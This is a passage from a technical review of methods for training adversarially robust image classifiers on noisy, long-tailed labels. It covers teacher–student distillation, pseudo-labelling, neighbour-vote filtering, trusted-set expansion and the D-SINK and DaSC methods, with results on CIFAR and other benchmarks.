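where $T$ is the transition matrix. The correct label must therefore be the most common one in each true class, by a margin that shrinks with each round. The result assumes unlimited data, equal class sizes in both the true and the given labels, and features that are equally similar for any two images of the same class and less similar across classes. It also replaces the softmax with a linear approximation.

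The settings in one of Jeong and Chung's illustrations give $b/a\approx1.34$. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the condition then works out as follows.

| Noise rate | Lead of the correct label over each wrong one | First model to correct every label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 8 |

The corrections have very low confidence. At 60% noise, model 5 gives a mislabelled image a probability of 12.7% for its true class and 12.3% for the wrong label it was given. Further rounds of distillation push every class's probability towards 10%, so too many rounds destroy the information about which class is correct.

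Jeong and Chung also tested a shortcut that assigns a probability of one half to each of the teacher's top two classes. It needs only one round, and works if the correct label is the most common one in each class, by any margin. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 85% symmetric noise, the teacher reached 35.3% accuracy, an ordinary student 38.3% and a student trained on the top two classes 42.2%. These accuracies are far below the perfect accuracy in the theory, probably because the features of real images don't separate the classes as neatly as the theory assumes.

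A student can improve on a teacher of the same size. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) explains why for linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Training on the teacher's predictions applies the penalty a second time. For a pattern of strength $\sigma^2$ in the data, the student keeps a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of what the teacher learned. It keeps 91% of a pattern ten times as strong as the penalty, but only 50% of one equal to it. Label noise distorts weak patterns most, so the student loses more noise than signal, although it also underestimates the true weights.

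Das and Sanghavi also proved that a student can correct every wrong label even when its teacher reproduces all of them. Their proof assumes two equally large classes, randomly flipped labels, unlimited data and fixed features that are orthogonal between classes and equally similar within each class. For one choice of penalty, this happens when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong. At low noise rates the teacher corrects the errors by itself, and close to 50% neither model corrects them.

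In their experiments, the student's lead over its teacher grew with the noise. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, the student was 0.04 points behind with no random label errors, and 2.5, 6.1 and 8.5 points ahead with random errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels. When the errors were confined to easily confused classes, the lead at 50% noise was smaller, at 5.8 points. These students trained only on the teacher's labels. Giving the teacher's labels a weight of 1.5 and the given labels a weight of −0.5 increased the 8.5-point lead to 10.0, which suggests that training slightly against very noisy labels can help. All these experiments used ordinary training on fixed features, so they do not show how large the gains would be for an adversarially trained student.

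### Soft labels make the training loss less noisy

A soft label can help even if it names the same top class as the hard label. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start from the loss that training is meant to minimise, averaged over all possible images and labels:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p^*_y(x)\,L(f(x),y)\Big]$$

Here $p^*_y(x)$ is the true probability that image $x$ belongs to class $y$. The formula weights every class by its probability, whereas a hard label replaces those probabilities with a single class drawn at random according to them.

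Suppose a blurred image is a truck with probability 0.8 and an automobile with probability 0.2, and a network outputs those probabilities. A hard label gives a loss of 0.22 if it is "truck" and 1.61 if it is "automobile", which averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.55. A soft label with the true probabilities gives 0.50 every time. Menon and colleagues prove that replacing hard labels with true probabilities never increases the variance of the training loss, and lowers it unless the loss is the same for every class an image could belong to. The student then minimises a more accurate estimate of $R$, which matters most when there are few examples.

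A real teacher supplies estimates $\hat p$ in place of $p^*$. For any fixed student $f$ and a bounded loss, the average squared gap between the student's training loss $\tilde R$ on $N$ images and the true loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\le\frac1N\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_y \hat p_y(x)L(f(x),y)\Big]+O\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat p(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\big)^2$$

More images reduce the first term but not the second, which depends only on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the truth. A more accurate teacher is therefore not always better. When Menon and colleagues trained teachers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, accuracy kept rising, but the probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

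Wrong labels add to the second term. A teacher that fits noisy data perfectly learns the probabilities of the given labels, $\sum_i p^*_i(x)T_{ij}$ for class $j$. In the earlier example of trucks with 60% noise, symmetric noise makes these probabilities too flat but leaves "truck" as the most probable class, whereas pair noise makes "automobile" the most probable. Under pair noise, the teacher's soft label varies less than the hard labels but consistently favors the wrong class.

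The bound also assumes that the teacher and student train on separate images, but OAT trains both on the same images. A teacher that has memorised an image's wrong label passes that label on to the student. Menon and colleagues suggest cross-fitting as a remedy. A simple version splits the data into parts and labels each part with a teacher trained on the others, so no teacher labels an image it was trained on. This requires training several teachers, but standard teachers take much less compute to train than the robust student.

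### Robustness needs more images but few more labels

The benefit of pseudo-labels for adversarial training is clearest in a model with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has $d$ values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each value. The attacker can change each value by up to $\epsilon$.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier proof that a single labelled example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy in this model. High robust accuracy from labelled data alone takes at least on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. It takes more because the attack on the linear classifier discussed earlier subtracts $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ from the margin of a correctly labelled input. Small errors across thousands of weights largely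 cancel in the classifier's score, but their absolute sizes add up in $\lVert w\rVert_1$.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the additional examples do not need labels. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Use the single labelled example as a classifier, with weights $y_1x_1$.
2. Give each of $m$ unlabelled inputs the pseudo-label $\hat y_i$ that this classifier predicts.
3. Add up the products $\hat y_ix_i$ to get the weights of the final classifier.

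If $\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2=\sqrt d$, $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $m\ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ for a fixed constant $c$, then with high probability the final classifier's robust error is at most 1%. This lower bound on $m$ matches, up to a constant factor, the number of inputs the known method needs when all of them are labeled.

The proof in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which covers a similar result, shows why imperfect pseudo-labels are good enough. The average of the products in step 3 splits into two parts:

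$$\frac1m\sum_i\hat y_ix_i=\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\hat y_iy_i\Big)\theta^*+\frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_i\hat y_iz_i$$

where $z_i$ is the random part of input $i$. If 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, the first bracket is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shorten the true direction $\theta^*$ without turning it, and the length does not affect a linear classifier's predictions. The second part becomes small beside the first as the number of inputs grows. The proof only needs the bracket to be at least 1/6, which means that about 58% of the pseudo-labels are right.

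In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the sufficient number of unlabelled inputs is larger than the sufficient number of labelled ones by a constant factor of 72, although both numbers are upper bounds. The theorems describe how the requirement grows with $d$, but they do not predict how many photographs a real task needs. For an input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the condition of Uesato and colleagues limits $\sigma$ to 0.23 while the typical class mean is 1 or −1 per value, which makes the problem far easier than telling cats from dogs.

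### Pseudo-labels in adversarial training

Both papers turned the idea into a training method. In robust self-training, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, a standard teacher learns from the labelled images and then pseudo-labels the unlabelled ones. A robust network trains on both sets with the TRADES loss. The teacher doesn't need to be robust because it only has to label unmodified images.

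Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 in this way gave 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES on the labelled images alone. Ordinary self-training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the robustness comes from the adversarial step and not from the pseudo-labels. Another test removed the labels from 531,000 extra images in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Pseudo-labelling those images increased robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training without them, and using their true labels instead added at most 1 point more.

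Unsupervised adversarial training, from Uesato and colleagues, has two variants. With fixed targets, a standard classifier labels the images once, and the robust network trains on attacked versions of them. With online targets, the network is trained to match its output on each attacked image to its own current output on the original, without a separate teacher.

| Training data (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
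|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled images | 32.5% |
| The same, plus 32,000 unlabelled images | 54.1% |
| The same, plus 32,000 images with true labels | 55.5% |

The middle row combines fixed and online targets, which worked better than either alone. Uesato and colleagues say this achieved over 95% of the gain from true labels, though the accuracies in the table give about 94%. With all 32,000 extra images, fixed targets clearly beat online targets on CIFAR-10.

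They explain the small difference between pseudo-labels and true labels by saying that most errors under attack come from unstable predictions. An adversarially trained network that they cite classified 87% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 46% under attack, so most of its errors under attack were on images it had classified correctly before. Teaching a network to keep its prediction stable when an image changes slightly requires the image but depends much less on its label. Their tests with deliberately worsened pseudo-labels support this explanation.

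The extra images have to be relevant. When Uesato and colleagues added web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, 200,000 of them gave 53.4% accuracy under a stronger attack, but 500,000 gave 49.0%. They attribute the drop to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. In the theory of *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, halving the share of relevant images doubles the number of relevant images needed, so the total number of extra images needed quadruples.

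In these experiments the original labels were correct but few, whereas a noisy dataset has many labels of uncertain quality. The closest equivalent with noisy data is to verify a few thousand labels, train a standard teacher on them and treat the other images as unlabelled. Without verified labels, the teacher must first average out the noise. The theorems also assume that all classes are equally common, so they don't show that a few labels are enough for a tail class.

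### Correct labels that no longer fit the attacked image

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) analyses how even correct labels become noisy when adversarial training copies them to attacked images. Suppose an attack makes a clear picture of a truck slightly ambiguous, so that its true label distribution is now 90% truck and 10% other classes. If many such images are all labelled "truck", about 10% of their labels are wrong in the statistical sense, even though "truck" is still the best single label for each image.

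Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on this effect for a one-step attack against an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities. With high probability, the share of wrong labels among $N$ attacked images is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack and $q$ is the average true probability of the given labels before the attack. $L$ limits how fast the true probabilities change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are bounds on their curvature. For small attacks, the bound rises with the size of the attack and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original is completely unambiguous, $q=1$ and the bound says nothing.

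Their most direct evidence comes from ordinary training on a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network overfitted badly when an attack of up to 16/255 had altered the images, but not when the images were unmodified. Random noise of up to 80/255 didn't cause overfitting either, which suggests that the cause is how an attack changes an image's content, not how large the change is.

The remedy is to give each attacked image a soft label from a robust teacher of the same architecture. Dong and colleagues raise the teacher's temperature to soften its output and blend in some of the original hard label. They choose the temperature and the proportion of the hard label to minimise the cross-entropy on attacked validation images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints.

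| Labels for the attacked images | CIFAR-10: best / last | CIFAR-100: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 47.35 / 41.42 | 24.79 / 19.75 |
| Soft labels, standard settings | 48.76 / 46.33 | 25.77 / 23.58 |
| Soft labels, tuned settings | 49.05 / 48.80 | 26.36 / 26.24 |

Tuned soft labels almost eliminate robust overfitting on both datasets, although the best checkpoint improves by less than 2 points. Some of the gain may come from the lower variance of soft labels in general, and this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of matching the attacked images better.

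The method also assumes that the original labels are correct. On CIFAR-10 the tuned blend keeps 20% of the hard label, so part of an annotator's error would remain in the target. Tuning on noisy validation labels would also push the settings towards reproducing the noise. A standard teacher that labels only the unmodified image, such as OAT's, gives soft labels that are less extreme than hard ones but do not reflect how a particular attack has changed the image.

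### When the teacher's labels are an improvement

All these benefits require that the teacher make fewer errors than the given labels contain and that its errors not be systematic. If 20% of the given labels are wrong and the teacher mislabels 25% of the training images, replacing every label makes the dataset worse. The teacher may still be useful for images without trustworthy labels, since its pseudo-labels would not replace better ones.

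Systematic errors do more harm because averaging reinforces them. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) analysed a student trained on new images labelled by a teacher. They assumed two equally large classes and fixed features like those of Das and Sanghavi. When the teacher is wrong on a small share of each class, the student can correct the teacher's errors. When the share is just under half, the student only matches the teacher. Above half, similar images mostly have the wrong label, and the student's accuracy falls below the teacher's, to 0%, as the data grow.

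Whether averaging can correct the labels depends on how annotators labelled each true class, not on how many labels in each given class are right. In the earlier example with 5,000 head images and 100 tail images, half of the images labelled as tail belonged to the head class. Averaging could still correct them because 98% of the head images carried the head label and the mislabelled ones resembled the rest of their class.

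The relabelled sample used to estimate the noise rate can also be used to test the teacher. The test counts, for each true class, how many wrong labels the teacher corrects and how many correct labels it replaces with wrong ones. For example, if the teacher corrects 90 labels and spoils 30 in a random sample of 500 images, the overall error rate falls by 12 points. But if 25 of the 30 spoiled labels come from a tail class with only 40 images in the sample, the labels for that class have become much less accurate.

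## Training the teacher on flawed data

The teacher learns from the same flawed data it has to correct, so the first decision is which images and labels to train it on.

### Which images and labels to use

| Training data | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A small trusted set with verified labels | Annotators' errors cannot mislead the teacher, whatever their pattern | Verification costs money, and tail classes may supply only a handful of images |
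| A filtered subset whose labels look correct | It removes many wrong labels without any verification | The filter also drops hard and rare images with correct labels, and it can pass systematic errors |
| The whole set with refurbished labels | It keeps every image, including those of tail classes | The teacher's mistakes become part of its own training data |

A trusted set is the safest choice when many examples in a class share the same wrong label, because no method can tell from the labels alone that the majority is wrong. However, it can contain too few images from small classes. Verifying 10% of CIFAR-10 gives 500 images per class, but verifying 10% of a tail class with 100 images gives only 10. Small classes are therefore worth verifying in full, which adds little work overall.

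Without verified labels, the teacher needs some other sign that a label is correct. The usual sign is a low loss, but correctly labeled images from rare classes often have high losses too. OAT instead uses a label's agreement with similar images. Its teacher combines refurbishment with filtering. It first replaces labels, then trains its classifier on a filtered subset and learns features from all the images.

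### OAT's teacher, step by step

OAT trains its teacher from scratch alongside the student. The first step happens once, at the start, and the others repeat in every epoch.

1. **Oversample.** Find the class with the most given labels and repeat random images from every other class until all classes match it. At an imbalance ratio of 50, this expands about 14,000 images to 50,000, and each image in the smallest class appears about 50 times.
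2. **Replace labels.** If the teacher gives some class a probability of at least 0.8, use that class as the label. Otherwise, keep the given label.
3. **Filter.** Find each image's 200 nearest neighbours in the teacher's feature space, where distance reflects how similar the network finds two images. Keep the image as clean only if its label matches the most common label among them.
4. **Train the classifier** on the clean images, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
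5. **Train the features** on all the images, with a contrastive loss that uses no labels.

Steps 4 and 5 contribute to a single loss. Li and colleagues also add a term that rewards the teacher for predictions that differ from the student's, so that the student has something to learn from them. The student then trains on the teacher's soft labels for every image, including those filtered out of the teacher's training data.

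The replacement rule always starts from the given label $y(x)$:

$$\tilde y(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_c p_c(x) & \text{if } \max_c p_c(x)\ge 0.8\\[2pt] y(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the teacher's probability for class $c$. A mistaken replacement therefore lapses if the teacher's confidence later falls below 0.8.

Label replacement depends on the filter. With 60% symmetric noise, a classifier that averages the labels of similar trucks gives "truck" a probability of only 0.40, which is too low to replace any label. If the filter keeps only the trucks labelled "truck", the classifier can learn to give that class a probability near 1 and can then relabel the trucks that the filter rejected.

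The contrastive loss in step 5 compares two altered versions of the same image. One version, $\tau_1(x)$, has only cropping and flipping, while the other, $\tau_2(x)$, has stronger changes. The loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\cos\big(h(F(\tau_1(x))),\;g(h(F(\tau_2(x))))\big)$$

where $F$ is the part of the teacher that computes features, and $h$ and $g$ are small added networks. Minimising the loss makes the two outputs point in the same direction, so the features come to depend on what the image shows and less on its framing or colour. Wrong labels cannot affect this term. It also supports the filter, because features that group images of the same class give more reliable neighbours.

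Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *SSR*, developed the replacement rule and the neighbour vote for ordinary training. They use the neighbour vote to select samples and the classifier to relabel them because each has a different weakness. A classifier that selects its own training data tends to confirm its mistakes, and it needs a warm-up period whose best length depends on the unknown noise rate. Neighbours are informative from the start, since even an untrained network places similar images near each other to some extent. For relabelling, however, the neighbours' noisy labels make it hard to set a confidence threshold, so the classifier does better.

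In their tests on CIFAR-10 with nominal 90% symmetric noise, only 19% of the labels were correct at the start, but more than 95% of the relabelled images received the right label. Their threshold is 0.8 for heavy synthetic noise, 0.9 for lighter noise and 0.95 for real datasets, while OAT uses 0.8 throughout.

OAT also keeps the teacher's learning rate at 0.1 for all 200 epochs, while the student's falls twice. Li and colleagues observed that the high rate slows the teacher's convergence and makes its predictions less certain, and that this improved the student's robustness. An epoch on one graphics card took 39 seconds for the teacher and 116 for the student, compared with 110 for ordinary PGD training.

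### Fitting the true labels of the training set

The student in OAT needs labels only for the images its teacher was trained on, so the teacher, unlike most classifiers, doesn't have to work on new images. Li and colleagues therefore define the teacher's goal as fitting the true labels of the training set, and argue that this calls for different training methods from those designed to do well on test data.

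The teacher's training accuracy, measured against the given labels, should level off near one minus the noise rate. If 40% of the given labels are wrong, even a perfect teacher matches only 60% of them. Memorising correct labels is harmless, but a higher accuracy is a sign that the teacher is memorising wrong ones too. A teacher that matches every given label is right about only 60% of the images and is useless for correcting labels.

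To correct a wrong label, the teacher has to generalise from other training images. Its accuracy on a clean test set indicates this ability, but less directly than its accuracy on a relabelled sample of the training images.

### When the neighbour vote works

Suppose an image's 200 neighbours all belong to its true class and annotators' errors in labelling them are independent. The expected votes in a ten-class dataset are as follows.

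| Noise | Votes for the true class | Votes for the leading wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric | 80 | 13 |
| 80% symmetric | 40 | 18 |
| 40% asymmetric | 120 | 80 |
| 60% asymmetric | 80 | 120 |

Symmetric noise splits the wrong votes among nine classes, so the true class wins easily at 60% noise. At 80% noise, chance variation would make a wrong class win for only about 1% of the images. Asymmetric noise gives all the wrong votes to one class, so the vote fails once more than half of a class has the same wrong label.

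The number of neighbours matters most just below that point. With 40% asymmetric noise, a vote among 200 neighbours is wrong for about 0.2% of the images, while a vote among 20 would be wrong for 13% and tied for another 12%.

This calculation describes the start of training. Later votes include labels the teacher has already changed, so the majority grows whether it is right or wrong. Under 60% asymmetric noise, a filter based on this vote would keep the trucks labelled "automobile" and reject the trucks labelled "truck". Every truck left in the clean set would then have a wrong label, up from 60% before filtering.

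Correcting for class size can reverse this result. If 60% of the trucks in balanced CIFAR-10 are labelled "automobile", 2,000 images are labelled "truck" and 8,000 are labelled "automobile". SSR divides the votes for each class by the number of images with that label, so the 80 votes for "truck" count as 0.040 and the 120 for "automobile" as 0.015, and "truck" wins. Li and colleagues describe an unweighted vote, but OAT's oversampling has a similar effect. It raises the number of images labelled "truck" to 8,000, compared with 3,000 mislabelled trucks, so a vote of 200 would favour "truck" by about 145 to 55.

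This works only if the errors run in one direction between classes of similar true size. If annotators label 60% of the cats as dogs and 60% of the dogs as cats, each label still covers 5,000 images, so weighting and oversampling have no imbalance to correct, and the vote fails.

Small classes cause another problem, because an image's neighbours cannot all share its true class. If a class has 100 images, at least 101 of any member's 200 neighbours belong to other classes. If all 101 come from one similar head class and the labels have 40% symmetric noise, the head class would win an unweighted vote by about 65 to 64. Giving more weight to tail labels would correct this result too.

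However, oversampling lets copies of an image vote for its own label. As Li and colleagues describe it, the vote runs on the oversampled data, where an image from the smallest class has about 49 copies at an imbalance ratio of 50. These copies are at zero distance and carry the same label, so they supply nearly a quarter of the 200 votes. With 60% symmetric noise, if the other 151 neighbours had no copies of their own, they would give the true class about 60 votes and each wrong class about 10. Adding the 49 copies would bring a wrong label to about 59 votes, almost enough to pass the filter. SSR avoids this problem by counting each distinct image once and weighting the votes by class size.

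Feng and colleagues tested selection by neighbours without relabelling on CIFAR-10. With 40% asymmetric noise, it gave 88.99% test accuracy at the best checkpoint and 88.20% at the last. Selection by loss gave 79.24% and 48.88%, worse than training on the whole noisy set, which gave 85.41% and 76.68%. But when they gave both methods the noise rate and set them to keep that share of images, selection by loss did better at this setting, with 85.41% at its best checkpoint against 83.36%. This contradicts their conclusion that selection by neighbours does better whether or not the noise rate is known.

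### OAT under asymmetric noise

Li and colleagues tested asymmetric noise on balanced CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both at the best checkpoint. RoBal corrects for class size but does not correct labels.

| Noise rate | PGD training | RoBal | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.84 / 46.99 | 80.78 / 45.58 | 83.47 / 48.56 |
| 40% | 76.22 / 45.59 | 77.74 / 45.19 | 83.65 / 48.82 |
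| 60% | 51.83 / 35.01 | 70.73 / 39.97 | 71.99 / 43.06 |

OAT loses no accuracy between 20% and 40% asymmetric noise, but at 60% its robust accuracy falls from 48.82% to 43.06% and its clean accuracy falls by almost 12 points. With 60% symmetric noise, its robust accuracy was 48.57%. A simple vote would start to fail between 40% and 60% asymmetric noise, which could explain the drop, although Li and colleagues do not offer this explanation. They name heavy asymmetric noise as OAT's main limitation and leave it to future work.

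The failure is only partial, since the student reached 72% clean accuracy. It could not have exceeded 60% if it had misclassified every example from the four classes that Li and colleagues mislabel. Class balancing probably accounts for much of this accuracy, since RoBal came within 1.3 points of OAT's clean accuracy without correcting any labels. OAT's advantage in robust accuracy was larger, at 3 points.

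The teacher helps less at low noise rates. At 20% noise, temporal ensembling, which has no separate teacher, beat OAT with 49.39% robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy was 4 points lower.

### Growing a trusted set

When one wrong label outnumbers the correct one, verified labels are the most dependable remedy. In *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels*, Xu, Quek and Chong (2021) start from a small verified set and expand it separately for each class, without using the noisy labels.

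1. Train 20 two-class networks to recognise the class. The positive examples are its verified images. The negative examples are verified images of other classes and random images from the noisy set. Each network gets a different random sample.
2. Add a noisy image to the trusted set, with this class as its label, if at least 19 of the 20 networks give it a probability of 0.9 or more.
3. Repeat both steps, using some of the added images as further positive examples.

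The method then trains five teachers on random samples of the expanded set, each with an equal number of examples from every class, and averages their predictions. If the averaged prediction is confident enough, the method blends it, as a soft label, with the current label. Otherwise it keeps the current label.

The expansion does not use the noisy labels, so their pattern cannot affect it. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The noise rates apply only to the five affected classes, so a 90% rate means that 45% of all labels are wrong. DivideMix, a widely used method that needs no verified labels, treats images with high losses as unlabelled.

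| Asymmetric noise rate | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Expanded trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.30 | 93.95 | 90.00 |
| 50% | 77.40 | 73.73 | 85.98 |
| 70% | 61.72 | 53.18 | 83.77 |
| 90% | 52.70 | 49.42 | 82.63 |

The trusted set helps once the correct label is no longer clearly in the majority. At 30% noise, DivideMix does better because most of the given labels it uses are right. The size of the trusted set also matters most under heavy noise. Verifying 1% of the images was enough at low noise rates, but accuracy dropped sharply at high rates. With 10% verified, accuracy stayed fairly level. The weight kept on the current label must also suit the noise level. With that weight at one half and a confidence threshold of 0.9, accuracy at 90% noise was only about 71%.

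The quality of the expanded set varies by class. Xu and colleagues ran their filter on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, where it accepted 4,204 and labeled 94% of them correctly. For cats, it accepted only 219 images and labeled about 80% of them correctly. On Clothing1M, about 85% of its labels were correct overall, but only 46% were correct in the worst class. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when most of the "trusted" labels in one class are wrong.

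Their results also show that the teachers were more accurate on images where they were confident. On CIFAR-10, the averaged teachers correctly classified 82.5% of all test images, and 98.0% of the 48% on which their confidence was at least 0.8. On Clothing1M, accuracy above the same threshold was 91.3%. A threshold that works on one dataset may have an error rate several times higher on another, so it is best to set it using images with verified labels.

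The method assumes that random noisy images make good negative examples. In a balanced set of ten classes, about 90% of random images belong to classes other than any given one. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the largest class makes up over a third of CIFAR-10, so over a third of its random negatives would belong to the class itself. Tail classes don't have this problem, but they have few verified images to start from.

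### Keeping rare classes in the filtered set

Filters tend to accept images from classes that the network finds easy or sees often. ERAT, a method from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, counters this with a quota for each class. It first scores every image by the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the given label:

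$$S(x,y)=\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2^2$$

The number of images with below-average scores sets the size of the clean set. ERAT divides this number among the $K$ classes in the proportions

$$R_k=\frac{(1-S_k)^{\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(1-S_j)^{\eta}}$$

where $S_k$ is the average score of class $k$ in the previous clean set. It then takes the lowest-scoring images in each class until the quota is full. With the chosen value $\eta=0.1$, the quotas are almost equal. A class with an average score of 0.1 gets only about 8% more images than one with a score of 0.6.

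In one CIFAR-10 example, image-dependent labeling errors left 27,634 of the 50,000 images labeled as a single class. Without per-class quotas, most of the images selected as clean came from that class. Near-equal quotas corrected this because the true classes were equal in size.

Equal quotas would suit truly imbalanced data less well. If 7,000 of the 14,000 images at an imbalance ratio of 50 passed the first test, each class would have a quota of about 700, but the smallest class has only 100 images. The filter would have to fill the rest of that class's quota with images from other classes that were mislabeled as belonging to it. Quotas proportional to the estimated true class sizes would avoid this.

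ERAT defends against poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training images so that the finished model fails on ordinary ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report accuracy on unmodified test images, so despite the method's name, their results provide no evidence about robust accuracy. ERAT has no separate teacher because the network labels the rejected images itself, but its quotas could still be used in training a teacher.

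### Combining two specialised helpers

Methods for label noise and methods for class imbalance can work against each other. *Dual-granularity Sinkhorn Distillation for Enhanced Learning from Long-tailed Noisy Data* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and 40% symmetric noise. The table gives test accuracy for the 30 largest, 40 middle and 30 smallest classes.

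| Method | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.77 | 31.43 | 16.93 |
| DivideMix (for noise) | 74.02 | 55.58 | 9.52 |
| Influence-balanced loss (for imbalance) | 42.77 | 34.77 | 26.48 |
| D-SINK | 68.03 | 57.82 | 44.11 |

Compared with ordinary training, DivideMix raised accuracy on the largest classes by 27 points but lowered it on the smallest, because it discards too many of their images as noise. The method for imbalance had the opposite effect. Someone who chooses a teacher by overall accuracy could easily miss the damage to rare classes.

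D-SINK, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, uses one model of each kind. The noise-resistant helper $f_N$ guides the label of each image, while the imbalance-resistant helper $f_L$ sets only the total for each class. The target for image $i$ is a soft label $q_i$, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,f_N(x_i)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i=\sum_i f_L(x_i)$$

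where $f$ is the model in training and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The solution has a simple form:

$$q_{ic}\;\propto\;u_c\sqrt{f_N(x_i)_c\,f(x_i)_c}$$

For each class $c$, the label starts from the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. The factor $u_c$ then scales all the probabilities for that class so that their total matches the total from $f_L$. Hong and colleagues find these factors with the iterative Sinkhorn algorithm, running 50 iterations per batch.

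The factors mostly affect images whose class is uncertain. If the two means are 0.7 for a head class and 0.3 for a tail class, and the tail class's factor is three times as large, the tail class's probability rises to 0.56 and the label changes. If the means are 0.98 and 0.02, it rises only to 0.06, and the image keeps its head-class label.

Separating the helpers' roles appears to matter. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise and imbalance, D-SINK reached 89.00% test accuracy. Training on both helpers' soft labels with equal weight gave 83.43%, and leaving out $f_L$ gave 81.50%. The two weak helpers account for only part of the 89.00%, because D-SINK adds its loss to that of TABASCO, a 2023 method already designed for both flaws, which reached 85.47% alone. Added to ordinary cross-entropy, D-SINK raised accuracy from 71.67% to 76.09%.

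On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and symmetric noise, UNICON, a noise-only method, beat D-SINK by more than a point at both noise rates. These results, from Hong and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that D-SINK was best in all 16 synthetic settings. The class totals may be a weak point, since $f_L$ learns from the noisy labels and has no protection against them.

### Recent methods for noisy long-tailed data

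Another way to judge a label is to compare the image with the centre, in feature space, of the class it is labelled as. Earlier methods computed each centre from confident images with that class's label. This is unreliable for tail classes because, under heavy symmetric noise, most images labelled as a tail class may belong to other classes.

*Distribution-Aware Robust Learning from Long-Tailed Data with Noisy Labels* (Baik, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents DaSC, a method that computes each class's centre from images under every label. It weights each image's features by the network's predicted probability for the class, so a tail image can help locate the centre of its true class even when its label is wrong. DaSC then divides the images into a clean and a noisy group by how well each fits the centre of its labelled class, and trains on the noisy group without labels. Replacing the earlier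 kind of centre with this one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.85 points at 40% symmetric noise.

The table compares test accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 10. The DaSC figures come from Baik and colleagues, and the rest come from Hong and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.16 | 62.88 | 23.63 | 32.05 |
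| TABASCO | 84.83 | 80.57 | 45.68 | 50.43 |
| D-SINK | 86.93 | 84.36 | 48.26 | 51.56 |
| DaSC | 87.12 | 88.85 | 54.40 | 53.66 |

DaSC is the older method, but it leads in all four settings. Hong and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Both papers give the same figures for ordinary training, which suggests closely matched data, but their networks and training lengths differ. DaSC also reached 86.01% on CIFAR-10 with real annotators' errors, compared with 82.89% for D-SINK.

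Either method could in principle replace OAT's teacher. Both papers thin the classes before adding noise, which is closer to how errors arise in practice than OAT's reverse order. Most work on noisy long-tailed data, including these two papers, does not test adversarial robustness, but that matters less for a standard teacher than for a student. A larger gap is that the accuracies above are for new test images rather than the mislabelled training images. Hong and colleagues did measure how many wrongly labelled training images each network classified correctly, and D-SINK did best among the methods they compared. Neither paper trained a robust student on the corrected labels, so it is unknown how much a student would benefit from the improvement.

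## Choosing the kind of teacher and when to stop training it

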